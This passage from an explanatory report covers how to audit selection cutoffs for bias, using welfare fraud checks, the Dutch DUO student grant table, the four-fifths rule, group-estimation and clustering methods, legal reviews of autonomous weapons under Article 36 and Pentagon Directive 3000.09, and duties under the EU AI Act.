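5. Repeat the count at lower and higher cutoffs.
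6. Read individual cases just above and just below the cutoff.
7. Find out what the rule does with missing values and whom the exemptions cover.
8. Repeat the count for combinations of groups.

The first two steps have to come before anyone sees results, so that nobody can adjust the purpose or the list of groups to fit the results.

In an invented example, a city pays a housing allowance to people who live alone, and some claimants don't live at the address they gave. The city wants to send an inspector to every claimant whose flat uses less than 30 liters of water a day. The property the city wants to detect is absence from the flat, and the proxy is low water use.

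People may use very little water at home because they are in the hospital for weeks, shower at work, or have a carer who washes them with a cloth. Officials would probably think of the hospital stays and miss the people washed by a carer, so it helps to ask home-care nurses and tenants' groups about such cases.

For the third step, the city needs cases selected without regard to suspicion. Suppose inspectors once visited 5,000 randomly chosen claimants, 4,000 under 70 and 1,000 aged 70 or over, and found 3 percent of each group absent. The city can apply the rule to these records as if it had been in force at the time.

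| Cutoff (liters a day) | Selected, under 70 | Selected, 70 and over | Residents wrongly selected, under 70 | Residents wrongly selected, 70 and over | Absent claimants missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.8% | 3.7% | 1% | 2% | 40% |
| 30 | 5.2% | 12.1% | 3% | 10% | 24% |
| 40 | 12.3% | 31.8% | 10% | 30% | 14% |

With a cutoff of 30 liters, a person aged 70 or over who lives in the flat is more than three times as likely to get a visit as a younger resident. If the city used 30 instead of 20, it would find 24 more absent claimants and visit 155 more people who live where they say they do. Half of those 155 are 70 or over, although that age group makes up a fifth of the sample. Someone can still argue for 30 with these effects in view.

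In this example, the ratio between the groups grows as the rule selects more people, whereas it shrank with the two bell curves earlier. Many older residents here use between 20 and 40 liters, and only the city's own records could have shown that.

Reading individual files reveals problems that a table doesn't show. Suppose the water company enters 25 liters whenever it can't read a meter. Those flats would all fall just below the cutoff, and the rule would select their tenants because of the unread meters. An auditor who reads fifty files on each side of the cutoff would probably notice the repeated number.

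Some buildings have one shared meter, so their flats have no individual readings. If the database stores a blank as zero, the rule selects every claimant in the building. DUO's table had the opposite effect: a missing address scored zero points, which put the student at the bottom of the list. The auditor has to check how the software handles blanks, because the written rule may not mention them.

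Exemptions need the same attention as the cutoff. The city might exempt anyone with a registered home carer, which would protect many older residents but not a woman whose daughter washes her and isn't registered as a carer.

If there are no past cases, the auditor can simulate them. For a weapon with a height minimum, growth tables and a list of body positions are enough to start. An auditor can also copy real records, change one characteristic and score them again, as Lighthouse Reports did with Rotterdam's model. But a simulation contains only the situations its makers thought of, so it can't replace the second step.

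### The four-fifths rule

After the counts are done, someone has to decide whether a gap between groups is large enough to matter. The best-known benchmark comes from guidelines on selection procedures that four American federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). If 60 percent of men and 45 percent of women pass a test, the ratio is 0.75, which is below the benchmark of 0.8.

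The regulation presents this as a rule of thumb. A smaller gap can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged some groups from applying. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers and could be due to chance, or if special recruiting has made the applicant pool unusual.

The exception for small numbers is essential. Suppose 10 men and 10 women apply, and the employer hires 5 men and 4 women. The ratio of the women's hiring rate to the men's is 0.8. If the employer hires one fewer woman, the ratio falls to 0.6.

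Chance alone often puts one group's selection rate below four-fifths of another's. If men and women each have a 50 percent chance of passing a test, and 20 of each take it, there is a 46 percent chance that one sex's pass rate will be below four-fifths of the other's. With 200 of each, the chance is about 3 percent. Even large groups can produce such gaps by chance if the rule rarely selects anyone. With 1,000 people in each group and a true selection rate of 3 percent in both, one group's rate falls below four-fifths of the other's more than a third of the time, because the comparison depends on only about 30 selected people per group.

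In very large samples, the benchmark can be too lenient. If a system admits 50 percent of one group and 45 percent of another, with 50,000 applicants in each, the ratio of the rates is 0.9. Chance can't explain this gap, and 2,500 more people in the second group would have got in at the first group's rate.

The four-fifths benchmark was also designed for employment decisions, where people want to be selected. It can hide a large gap when applied to the people a fraud check leaves alone, as Scanlan's paradox predicts. In 2014 DUO left about 97 percent of students with a non-European background and about 99.5 percent of students of Dutch origin unvisited. The ratio of those rates is 0.97, above four-fifths, although the first group was about six times as likely to get a visit. When selection is harmful, the auditor should compare selection rates.

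The federal government is abandoning the guidelines. The Office of Personnel Management removed references to them from federal hiring regulations on 31 July 2026, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. The EEOC planned a final action in November 2026 to rescind its interpretive rules based on them, effective January 2027, but the National Law Review reported that the agency had not yet issued the rule. Auditors can still use the ratio as a quick screen if they also report the two selection rates and the number of people each rate is based on.

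### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a group makes up 3 percent of the population, and a rule selects its members at twice the rate of everyone else. An auditor who draws a random sample wants an 80 percent chance of detecting this, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is no gap. The standard approximation for comparing two percentages gives these sample sizes:

| Selection rate, everyone else | Selection rate, small group | Group members needed | Total sample needed |
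|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 90 | 3,000 |
| 5% | 10% | 190 | 6,400 |
| 1% | 2% | 1,020 | 34,000 |

In every row, the sample would contain about 20 selected members of the group, compared with about 10 under equal treatment. A smaller sample would make those two numbers too hard to tell apart. The rarer selection is, the larger the sample needed to reach these counts.

If the auditor knows who belongs to the group, drawing equal numbers from the group and from everyone else cuts the total sample from 3,000 to about 400 in the first row, and from 34,000 to about 4,600 in the last.

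An agency that can run the rule on its complete records doesn't need a sample to measure selection rates. Error rates are harder to measure because someone has to check whether the rule was right about each person. Suppose 3.6 percent of people misuse a grant, as in DUO's random sample of 2014, and a rule misses 20 percent of the misuse in the small group and 10 percent elsewhere. Only about one person in 900 would be in the small group and misusing the grant. Inspectors would have to make about 83,000 random visits to find 90 such people, and DUO could pay for only a few thousand a year.

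A result of zero can also mislead. If a rule selects none of the 30 wheelchair users in a sample, their true selection rate could still be almost 10 percent. When a sample includes so few people from a group, it makes more sense to recruit members of that group for the test. A company that sells age checks could pay 200 adults with Down syndrome to try its software, and would learn more from them than from another million ordinary photos.

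### Testing without group data

These tests require the auditor to know which group each person belongs to. Age and sex are usually on file, but ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation often are not. EU data protection law restricts collecting such data, as Holstege and colleagues point out. The EU's AI Act may allow an exception where the data are strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias, but it is still unclear how the two laws interact.

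#### Names and addresses

American lenders rarely know their applicants' race, so they often estimate it. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) identifies Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding as the usual method. It starts with the share of people with the applicant's surname who belong to a racial group, then adjusts that share for the racial make-up of the applicant's neighborhood.

Suppose a group makes up 3 percent of the national population and 30 percent of people with a certain surname. If an applicant with that surname lives in a neighborhood where the group makes up 9 percent of residents, the estimated probability that the applicant belongs to the group rises from 30 to about 58 percent. The audit then counts this applicant as 0.58 of a member and 0.42 of a non-member. A newer version of the method also uses first names.

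These fractions make the gap between groups look smaller. Suppose the estimates add up to the right total, but actual members of the group are given an average estimate of only 60 percent. If the rule selects 20 percent of the group and 10 percent of everyone else, the auditor will see about 16 percent against 10, a ratio of 1.6 instead of 2. An auditor who finds no gap this way may have missed a moderate one.

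The example also assumes that errors in the estimates are unrelated to the rule. Sharma warns that this assumption fails when the feature being tested is also an input to the estimate. This happens, for example, when a ZIP code cutoff is tested using groups inferred partly from addresses. The method is also useless for some groups, such as people with disabilities, because disability can't be inferred from a surname.

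#### Figures from a statistics office

A statistics office may hold real data on origin and can supply totals without revealing anything about an individual. DUO's table suits this approach because it used few categories. With four types of education, five age bands and eight known distances, there are 160 combinations. The office reports how many students are in each combination and how many of them have a non-European background. The auditor works out which combinations score as high risk and adds up the students. (A few older students got extra points for other reasons, so the result is not quite exact.)

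Statistics Netherlands rounds its counts to the nearest ten and does not publish results for groups smaller than ten. In a population of about 250,000, this hardly affects the large groups, but a group of 14 students appears as 10 and a group of 8 is left out. The auditor also can't study anything the office didn't count, so the request should include the combinations of groups from the eighth step.

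#### Clustering

If nobody has group data, software can sort people by their other features and show where the selections are concentrated. Holstege and colleagues tried this on DUO's records, using a method that two other researchers had developed to find users whom recommendation systems serve badly. For the students, it works like this:

1. Put all the students in one cluster.
2. Among the clusters not yet tried, take the one in which the high-risk label varies most. For a yes-or-no label, variation is greatest when half the cluster has it.
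3. Split that cluster in two, so that students in the same half match as closely as possible in education, age and distance.
4. Keep the split if both halves are large enough. Otherwise undo it.
5. Return to step 2 until there is no cluster left to try.

The published version also requires that at least one half of a split have an average at least as high as the original cluster's. This condition is always met, because two halves can't both be below the average of the whole. The minimum size therefore determines the number of clusters. The team tried minimums from 5,000 to 30,000 students and kept the one that separated the clusters most clearly.

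Software that searches for differences will find some even in random data. Holstege and colleagues therefore built the clusters from 80 percent of the records and tested them on the other 20 percent. When they simulated data with no real bias, the differences disappeared in the records held back for testing. They also applied a stricter standard of significance, because each extra cluster adds another chance of a false alarm.

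For 2014, the method found three clusters without using the students' origin. The team then estimated the last column from the statistics office's figures.

| Students in the cluster | Typical members | Labeled high risk | Non-European background (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35,042 | Vocational students, often living near their parents | 50% | 41% |
| 123,203 | Mostly students in higher professional education | 19% | 17% |
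| 56,354 | University students only, mostly living far from their parents | 3% | 10% |

The clusters correspond to differences in origin, so the method gave a correct lead. The high-risk rates were bound to differ between clusters, because DUO calculated the label from education, age and distance, and the software sorted students by the same three features. The useful result is the description of the first cluster, which should make an auditor ask who these students are. Without the figures on origin, the answer would have depended on someone knowing which families' children go to vocational schools and live close to home.

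Three clusters are also too coarse to measure the gap. If origin made no difference within a cluster, these percentages would imply that students with a non-European background were about 1.5 times as likely as others to have a high-risk score, but the full counts for students with a known distance give a ratio of 2.3.

The method can miss some people entirely. Holstege and colleagues left out the 34,050 students whose distance was unknown, because the table gave no real prediction for them. An auditor who relied only on the clusters would therefore have overlooked how the table affected refugees with no parental address on file. Each cluster also had to have at least 5,000 members, so a few hundred students with a disability could not have formed their own.

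### A test for proxies

Another kind of test examines each feature before any rule exists. Nirek Sharma of Upstart, an American company that runs an AI-based lending marketplace, published one in November 2026. Upstart paid for the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

The idea is to look for any value of a feature, or any narrow range of values, in which one group is heavily concentrated. For numbers such as income, the auditor can divide people into ten equal bands and find the group's share in each. The test flags the feature if the highest share reaches

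T = B*π* / (1 − *π* + B*π*),

where *π* is the group's share of the whole population. B is the Bayes factor, which here means how many times as common the value must be among members of the group as among everyone else.

The formula comes from the arithmetic of odds. Before anyone looks at the feature, the odds that a person belongs to the group are *π* / (1 − *π*). Learning that the person has a value B times as common among members as among non-members multiplies those odds by B. Converting the new odds back into a share gives T.

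With B set at 19, the flag is triggered at 95 percent for a group that makes up half the population, 83 percent for one that makes up a fifth, and 37 percent for one that makes up 3 percent. A fixed limit of 95 percent would be much less fair to small groups, because it would require a Bayes factor of about 614 for the 3 percent group.

Checking the most revealing band can reveal a concentration that correlation misses, because correlation averages over everyone. In one of Sharma's synthetic examples, members of a group were concentrated in one part of a feature's range. Even at the strongest setting, the correlation between the feature and the group was only 0.02, but members made up 91 percent of one band. An auditor who used only correlation would have approved the feature.

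Narrower bands let the test find smaller pockets but also make it more likely to flag a feature by chance. Sharma therefore recommends using the lower end of the margin of error around the measured share, instead of the share itself.

The result then depends on B, which Sharma leaves to the organization. One suggestion is to be guided by features that lenders already accept, such as credit scores, even though these differ between groups. Letting the organization choose B makes the test rather easy to pass, because a company can set B just above the factor of any feature it wants to keep.

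DUO's data show how much the choice of B matters. Students with a non-European background were about 19 percent of the students in the clustering study and 41 percent of the worst cluster, which gives odds of 0.23 and 0.69 and a Bayes factor of about 3. That cluster would be right at the limit with B set to 3, but with B set to 19, the test would not flag it until 82 percent of its students had a non-European background. Yet DUO's rule gave students with a non-European background high-risk scores at twice the rate of students of Dutch origin.

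Neither Sharma nor Holstege and colleagues made this calculation, and it is rough because Sharma's test is meant for single features, while a cluster combines three. But the most revealing single value would also pass at 19. At the lowest vocational levels, 63 percent of students had a non-European background, which is a Bayes factor of 6 or 7.

If a rule selects exactly the people who have a certain value, the Bayes factor of that value for any group is the group's selection rate divided by everyone else's. A setting of 19 would therefore allow a rule that selected one group at 18 times the rate of everyone else. The four-fifths rule, inverted for harmful selections, would flag a rule at 1.25 times.

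Sharma's proxy test addresses disparate treatment, the use of a protected characteristic or a stand-in for it, and Sharma says that disparate impact needs its own test. Features that pass individually can still reveal a person's group when a model combines them. A proxy test is a reasonable way to decide which features to examine first, but it can't replace measuring whom the finished rule selects and how often it is wrong about them.

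### What no advance test can find

A test's results can become outdated when the population changes from the one in the records. DUO's grant went to 248,649 students in 2014 and 50,233 in 2019, because new students in higher education no longer received it. When Holstege and colleagues repeated their clustering on the 2019 data, they found two clusters instead of three, with high-risk rates of 46 and 17 percent, although the points in the table had not changed.

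People may also change their behavior in response to the rule. A student who planned to cheat and learned that the points in DUO's table dropped sharply at 10 km could register at an address 11 km from home instead of 9.

Testing a cutoff also doesn't show how staff will use the scores. Testing DUO's points table could not have shown that hand selection would roughly triple the ratio between the groups. An agency can hold a rehearsal in which staff choose from invented files that differ only in the student's name or neighborhood. This would catch some problems, but staff who know they are in a trial may be more careful than on an ordinary day with 300 names to get through.

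Some outcomes are never recorded. Of the 298,882 students in the 2014 and 2019 data, DUO had a known outcome for 3,179, or about 1 percent. Nobody knows which of the others misused the grant, so nobody can calculate how many cases the rule missed in each group. A website that turns away a 30-year-old may never learn the visitor's real age. An army that counts every man it kills as a fighter will have no record of the civilians among them.

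## Legal review of weapons

Before using a weapon, an army needs to find out whether it selects the wrong people, and a treaty requires most countries to conduct a legal review. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires any state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

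### Who reviews weapons

The Protocol has more than 170 parties, but the United States, Israel and India are not among them. Lawyers disagree about whether customary law requires states outside the Protocol to review weapons. The United States has had its own review policy since 1974. A party that buys a weapon has the same duty to review it as one that develops it, so a party that imports a drone can't rely on the exporter's approval alone.

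Few states seem to review weapons systematically. Estimates of how many have a regular procedure have usually been around twenty or lower, though other states may conduct reviews without saying so.

Article 36 doesn't require a state to publish its conclusions, and publishing a full review could reveal to an enemy what a sensor fails to detect. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson says the department cannot comment on its review of any particular weapon. Keeping a sensor's weaknesses secret is reasonable, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from learning whether any reviewer has ever checked how a target profile affects children or disabled people. A government could at least publish a list of the groups it tests for.

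### A height minimum under review

Suppose government lawyers have to review an autonomous weapon whose target profile excludes everyone shorter than 1.5 m, as in the earlier example.

A legal review starts with a description of the weapon and its intended use. According to the ICRC, the reviewer must be satisfied that the weapon is lawful in its normal or expected circumstances of use, so the description must state those circumstances. A description such as "detects enemy personnel" is too vague. The lawyers need to know the height cutoff, how the sensor estimates height, what else is in the target profile, where and for how long the army intends to use the weapon, and who can change its settings.

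Lawyers reviewing a weapon need both test data and data on the local population. Suppose the weapon's target profile excludes anyone shorter than 1.5 m, and the manufacturer reports that in 1,000 trials it never fired at anyone below that height. This shows only that the software follows the profile. To judge the profile itself, the lawyers need estimates of how many people taller than 1.5 m in the area where the army plans to use the weapon are fighters, adult civilians and children. These estimates need to be based on heights in that population, not on growth tables from another country.

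The tests also have to cover the distances at which the weapon will operate. A camera measures an angle, and software combines it with an estimated distance to calculate a height. Suppose each pixel covers 2 cm at 100 m, and therefore 20 cm at 1,000 m, and that the random error in measured height has a standard deviation of one pixel:

| Distance | Standard deviation of the error | Boys who measure above 1.5 m on their tenth birthday | Soldiers 1.65 m tall who measure below 1.5 m |
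|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 2 cm | 3% | 0% |
| 500 m | 10 cm | 15% | 7% |
| 1,000 m | 20 cm | 28% | 23% |

Errors in estimating distance make this worse. If the software overestimates the distance by 10 percent, it will measure a 1.40 m tall child as 1.54 m. A trial with adult soldiers standing 100 m away would reveal none of these errors.

At SIPRI's 2025 workshop, experts considered a hypothetical munition that held its fire when it detected arms raised above the head. Several pointed out that people surrender differently in different cultures and that datasets often contain too few examples of surrender. The experts broadly agreed that a weapon that could not recognize local ways of surrendering could not lawfully be used against people. A reviewer would therefore need staged tests with people from the region where the weapon would be used.

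With the description and the data in hand, the lawyers can turn to the legal questions:

- Does a treaty ban this kind of weapon? If it lies on the ground and explodes when a person comes near, it may be an anti-personnel mine, which most states have banned whatever height sets it off.
- Is it indiscriminate by nature? A weapon is unlawful everywhere if nobody can reliably direct it at a specific military target or limit its effects as the law requires.
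- Could soldiers use it lawfully in the planned circumstances? They may attack only lawful targets, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and must take all feasible precautions.

If the army wants to use the weapon in a town, the answer to the last question is almost certainly no, because the rest of the profile would have to distinguish fighters from all the taller civilians.

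Experts disagree about how specific a target profile must be. SIPRI reports that some find very general profiles hard to reconcile with the duty to judge each target individually, while others think the law gives armies broad discretion. SIPRI considers a criterion to fall outside this discretion if it is unreasonable and causes foreseeable, systematic errors. Growth tables make the errors of a height minimum easy to foresee. SIPRI adds that a state can breach its duty to take precautions through negligence alone, so never having asked for a breakdown by age would be a weak excuse for a government.

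Because Article 36 refers to "some or all" circumstances, reviewers can approve a weapon with conditions. The ICRC thinks a rigorous review should already produce many of the limits it wants in a treaty, such as limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of strikes. An operator should be able to check each condition. "Do not use near children" requires the operator to know who is there, which may be what the army wanted the sensor to detect. But an operator can check whether the weapon is inside a fenced area, whether its two-hour limit has passed and whether the video link that lets someone stop it is working.

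### When a new setting needs a new review

The ICRC says states must review a weapon again after any modification that alters its function or effects. This includes changes to how it selects targets, for example through machine learning. Lowering the height minimum from 1.5 m to 1.4 m might mean changing one digit in a settings file, but the share of boys above the cutoff on their tenth birthday would rise from about 3 percent to more than a third. The ICRC's standard clearly requires a new review after this change.

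Reviewers can approve a range of settings so that commanders don't have to wait for lawyers every time they adjust a sensor to the terrain. For example, reviewers might allow any minimum height from 1.5 m to 1.7 m after testing the weapon at 1.5 m, the setting that exposes the most people. The software should reject values outside the range and record every change and who made it.

Reviewing a system at one threshold provides little information about a more permissive one. This matters for a system like Lavender, whose cutoff the Israeli military reportedly lowered. Such software may also never undergo a weapons review. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, distinguishes autonomous weapons, which apply force themselves, from decision-support systems, which only inform human decisions. Article 36 covers new "means or methods of warfare" as well as weapons, so a state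 can review its targeting software, but lawyers disagree about when it must.

### What the Pentagon requires

The United States has the most detailed public rules. The Department of Defense issued *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, usually called Directive 3000.09, in January 2023. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the order also requires yearly reviews after that, the directive's first fixed review schedule. The deadline was 3 September, but the 2023 version appears to be the latest the Pentagon has published.

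That version of the directive requires a legal review of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system it covers. Many autonomous weapons also need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. Exceptions include weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as missiles. An autonomous weapon with a height minimum would need senior approval, because it selects people as targets. The directive does not cover mines.

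Testing has to be realistic and allow for enemies who adapt. The senior officials also have to check that the way a weapon selects targets "accounts for risks to non-targets". A reviewer could use this clause to ask for results by age, sex and disability, though the directive doesn't mention such a breakdown.

The directive has one sentence on bias, a promise to "take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias in AI capabilities", which is one of five ethical principles for AI. It doesn't specify which groups to test or the maximum gap allowed between them, though it does direct officials to develop "concrete, testable requirements" for applying the principles. The sentence also covers only AI. A weapon that measures height with a laser scanner and compares it to a cutoff may contain no AI, yet the cutoff can wrong the same people.

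Whether a new cutoff needs new senior approval depends on how officials worded the original approval. The directive requires another review if the algorithms, intended targets or intended surroundings "substantially differ" from what they approved, so that the change falls outside the scope of the approval. A cutoff of 1.4 m is probably outside an approval that specified a minimum of 1.5 m, but may be within one that specified "an adjustable height minimum". The directive separately requires legal reviews of modifications, and tests after software changes to check that critical safety features still work. A cutoff meant to protect children ought to count as such a feature, but the directive doesn't specify whether it does.

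Designers must also show that they can reprogram a weapon quickly to correct unintended behavior. This is sensible, since the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had criteria that were far too broad. But quick reprogramming also allows a cutoff to be changed faster than anyone can review the change. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior approvals, but a separate legal review is still required.

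The rewrite could weaken the rules. A week after Trump's order, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary to warn against shortening tests and to ask how the new directive would protect civilians in countries that host American forces (Gallego, 2026). He also quoted the order's aim to "adapt commercial or open-source AI technologies". Adapting these technologies could make reviews harder if the military can't find out what data a company used. Some government representatives told SIPRI that they would never buy a system without access to its training data, but SIPRI could not tell how many states share this view.

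### Weapons whose targets nobody knows in advance

A legal review of a rifle doesn't have to cover whom a soldier will shoot, because the soldier decides that later. With an autonomous weapon, part of that decision is already in the target profile, and the rest depends on who comes within range. This raises the question of whether lawyers can review such a weapon at all, months or years before anyone knows where it will operate.

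A legal review can be useful if it approves a weapon only for narrow conditions. An approval for use against one type of radar, in a desert without civilians, for one hour, covers a manageable number of possibilities, but an approval for "urban operations" covers so many that the review would have little value. Learning systems are the hardest to review. The ICRC argues that a weapon may be indiscriminate by nature if it changes after activation in ways that its user can't predict.

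The ICRC also wants the commander who activates a weapon to make sure in advance that every strike it might carry out would be lawful, whoever or whatever sets it off, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. Sari thinks this can't fully satisfy the duty to verify targets. Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. Sari divides this duty into four parts:

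1. gathering information
2. judging how reliable it is
3. deciding how the law classifies the target
4. identifying the particular person or object

When a commander activates the weapon, nobody has yet identified the particular person or object, so the duty to verify the target continues until someone or something has. Sari points out that this affects other duties too. The rule against excessive civilian harm applies only to attacks on military targets, so a commander can't finish weighing that harm without first verifying the target.

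How much verification remains after activation depends on the target. Before launching a weapon against enemy radars, an operator can establish that only military equipment in the area emits a certain signal, and the weapon then has to find the source. With a height minimum, a reading of 1.62 m picks out a person but gives almost no information about whether they are a fighter. The operator can't supply that information in advance either, because people taller than 1.5 m are not a legal category. Reviewers could use Sari's list to ask who or what performs each part of the verification, and when.

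The dispute also affects how much human control a weapon needs. The ICRC maintains that people may not delegate legal judgments to machines. If the ICRC is right, and Sari is right about timing, an army could hardly use an autonomous weapon when someone still has to judge a target's legal status after launch, unless a human can make that judgment before the strike.

### Does the ban on adverse distinction apply to attacks?

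The law of war forbids "adverse distinction", its term for discrimination, based on race, religion, sex or similar criteria. A state may not, for example, give some prisoners less food because of their sexual orientation. SIPRI explains that the ban also covers indirect discrimination, such as serving every prisoner the same meal when some can't eat it for religious reasons. This rule on indirect discrimination resembles the European test that the Greek height rule failed. Drawing on human rights law, SIPRI describes a distinction as arbitrary if it treats people worse than others in a comparable situation because of a characteristic such as sex or age, without an objective and reasonable justification.

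Everyone agrees that the ban protects people in a state's power, such as prisoners and the inhabitants of occupied territory, but there is disagreement about whether it also applies to attacks. The treaty articles that contain it mostly concern how a state treats people it holds or governs, which is an argument that it does not. Some states and legal experts think it does, but most states have not taken a position.

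The answer makes little practical difference for many errors. For example, an attack on a tall civilian man is already unlawful because he is a civilian, whether or not the weapon treats men worse than women.

A ban on discrimination in targeting would add more to existing law where that law tolerates some civilian deaths. Suppose software estimates how many civilians are near a target and is accurate for most of a city, but counts only half the people in the districts of one minority. Commanders use the same limit on expected deaths everywhere. Each strike might look acceptable on the available figures, but a strike in those districts would kill about twice as many civilians as a strike elsewhere with the same estimate. The rule against excessive harm applies to one attack at a time and does not explicitly address how deaths are divided between groups. The ban would make the difference between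 the districts a legal issue in its own right.

SIPRI argues that states must prevent such effects even if the ban doesn't apply, because their duty to take constant care to spare civilians covers all civilians. This argument is persuasive when a military knows about the undercount or could easily have found it, but weaker when nobody could reasonably have foreseen the error, since the duty to take precautions extends only to what is feasible.

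### Bias and the talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than ten years. In March 2024, Austria, Belgium, Canada, Costa Rica, Germany, Ireland, Mexico, Panama and Uruguay submitted a working paper called *Addressing bias in autonomous weapons*. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2024), published by SIPRI, reports that the nine states pointed to growing evidence of gender and racial bias in AI and warned that such systems reproduce existing inequalities. It cites the working paper among warnings that bias could make targeting assessments inaccurate, which would make bias a problem under the existing law of war as well as an ethical one.

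One obstacle is that delegates don't agree on what "bias" means. In a neutral sense, a weapon programmed to attack only one type of tank is biased toward that tank, as its users intend. In the other sense, bias is unfair treatment of a group of people. Blanchard and Bruun found that states that raise the issue nearly always mean unfair treatment, and suggest defining the term that way. The Pentagon's phrase "unintended bias" excludes the tank example, but it could also exclude a cutoff whose designers knew about its effect on a group and accepted it.

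In its 2025 report, SIPRI made three recommendations to states:

- build up the expertise to look for bias when they buy military AI
- say what they think the law of war requires them to do about it
- take bias into account when they decide what limits to place on weapons

For weapons reviews, SIPRI suggests testing whether a system's results differ between demographic groups. Most of the experts it consulted would go further, keeping autonomous weapons out of populated areas and allowing them to attack only objects that are military by nature. Autonomous weapons could then not select people, so they could not use a minimum height to do so. SIPRI leaves open whether the law requires states to take steps against bias or whether such steps are only good practice.

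On 21 November 2026, the convention's review conference in Geneva gave its group of experts until 2028 to draft an instrument by consensus. States will decide whether the instrument is binding only after it is drafted. Jurist, a legal news site, reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. Because the convention works by consensus, their opposition was enough to block a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate for binding rules.

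The draft text that the group's chair circulated on 5 June 2026, which Sari quotes, defines these weapons by their ability to find, choose and attack a target without a human operator intervening. The definition doesn't require AI, so it would include a weapon that relies on a simple height cutoff. The group had already agreed in its 2023 report that states should, "when necessary", restrict the types of target a weapon can attack and the duration, area and scale of its use. This wording lets each state decide when a limit is needed. SIPRI found in 2025 that the outcome documents of these talks did not reflect the concerns about bias, and under the consensus rule a single state can keep those concerns out of the new instrument too.

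## Audit duties for civil systems

No treaty requires a benefits office, an employer or a platform to review a cutoff the way Article 36 requires a state to review a weapon. Whether anyone must test the cutoff before use depends on the country, what the system decides and, in the EU, whether the software counts as artificial intelligence.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, excludes systems used only for military purposes. Most of its duties apply to "high-risk" systems. An annex lists the high-risk uses, which include hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. The entry on benefits covers AI that public authorities use to judge whether people are eligible for essential help, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim it.

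The Act's annex doesn't mention selection for investigation, and courts have yet to rule on whether it covers scores like Rotterdam's. An agency could argue that it doesn't, because such a score only picks people for a check and decides nothing about their benefits. That argument is rather weak, since the purpose of the check is to find benefits to reduce or reclaim. The Act also exempts some systems that only prepare a decision, but never those that profile individuals.

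The company or agency that develops a high-risk system must examine its data for biases likely to lead to discrimination, and take steps against them. Where appropriate, the system's instructions must describe how well it performs for particular groups.

A public body that uses the system has to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before the first use. The assessment must describe:

- how, how often and for how long the body will use the system
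- which groups of people it is likely to affect, and what harm it could do them
- how humans will oversee it
- what the body will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

The second item resembles the list of people who could fall on the wrong side of a cutoff. But the Act does not require the public body to calculate selection rates or test the cutoff it plans to use. If the developer tested the score at one cutoff and the public body chooses another to suit its staffing, both could meet their duties without anyone measuring the resulting gap in selection rates.

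#### When the duties apply

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, set new dates:

| System | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| New system for a use on the list, such as benefits or hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| New system that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
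| Older system intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Any other older system | Only after a significant change in its design |

Officially, the delay is because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published their first standard for the Act, on quality management, in October 2026.

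A city that starts using a welfare score in November 2027 therefore has until August 2030 to comply. A bank could keep using an older credit score indefinitely if it doesn't change the design. The regulation doesn't specify whether moving a cutoff counts as a significant change in design.

#### Whether a points table is AI

A points table like DUO's is probably not AI under the Act. The Act's definition requires that a system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions, and its preamble excludes systems that only execute rules written entirely by people. DUO's software only applied numbers that officials had chosen.

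The boundary is less clear than this suggests. Officials set the weights with the help of student data. If a statistical program had calculated them, the table would have been closer to a learned model, even though a clerk could have applied it by hand. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which are not binding, exclude basic data processing and some simple forms of prediction but leave room for dispute about ordinary statistical methods. A system without machine learning may still fall under the Act, which also covers some systems that draw inferences from rules or stored knowledge. For high-risk systems built without training a model, the Act's data requirements apply only to the test data.

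This is a serious gap. A table that gave one group high-risk scores at twice the rate of another could fall outside the Act, while a fairer learned score would have to comply. An agency could avoid the duties by having officials write the weights themselves. Other EU law still applies. Data protection law requires an impact assessment for high-risk profiling whatever the technology, and the ban on indirect discrimination, which decided the Dutch student's case, also covers handwritten rules.

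#### Sensitive data for finding bias

The AI Act originally gave only developers of high-risk systems permission to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias. Since 27 July 2026, a new Article 4a has extended this permission to organizations that use high-risk systems and to those that develop or use other AI systems.

The organization may use the data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would be inadequate for the purpose. It must protect the data, give no other party access, delete them once it has corrected the bias, and record why it needed them. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection bodies had asked for a test of strict necessity, and the final text includes one.

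These conditions could make an audit like the one of DUO difficult. Statistics Netherlands supplied totals by origin for that audit, and an agency that can get such totals may find it hard to show that it needs individual records. The ban on access by others could keep the data from an outside auditor. If a points table is not AI, Article 4a gives no permission to use sensitive data to test it.

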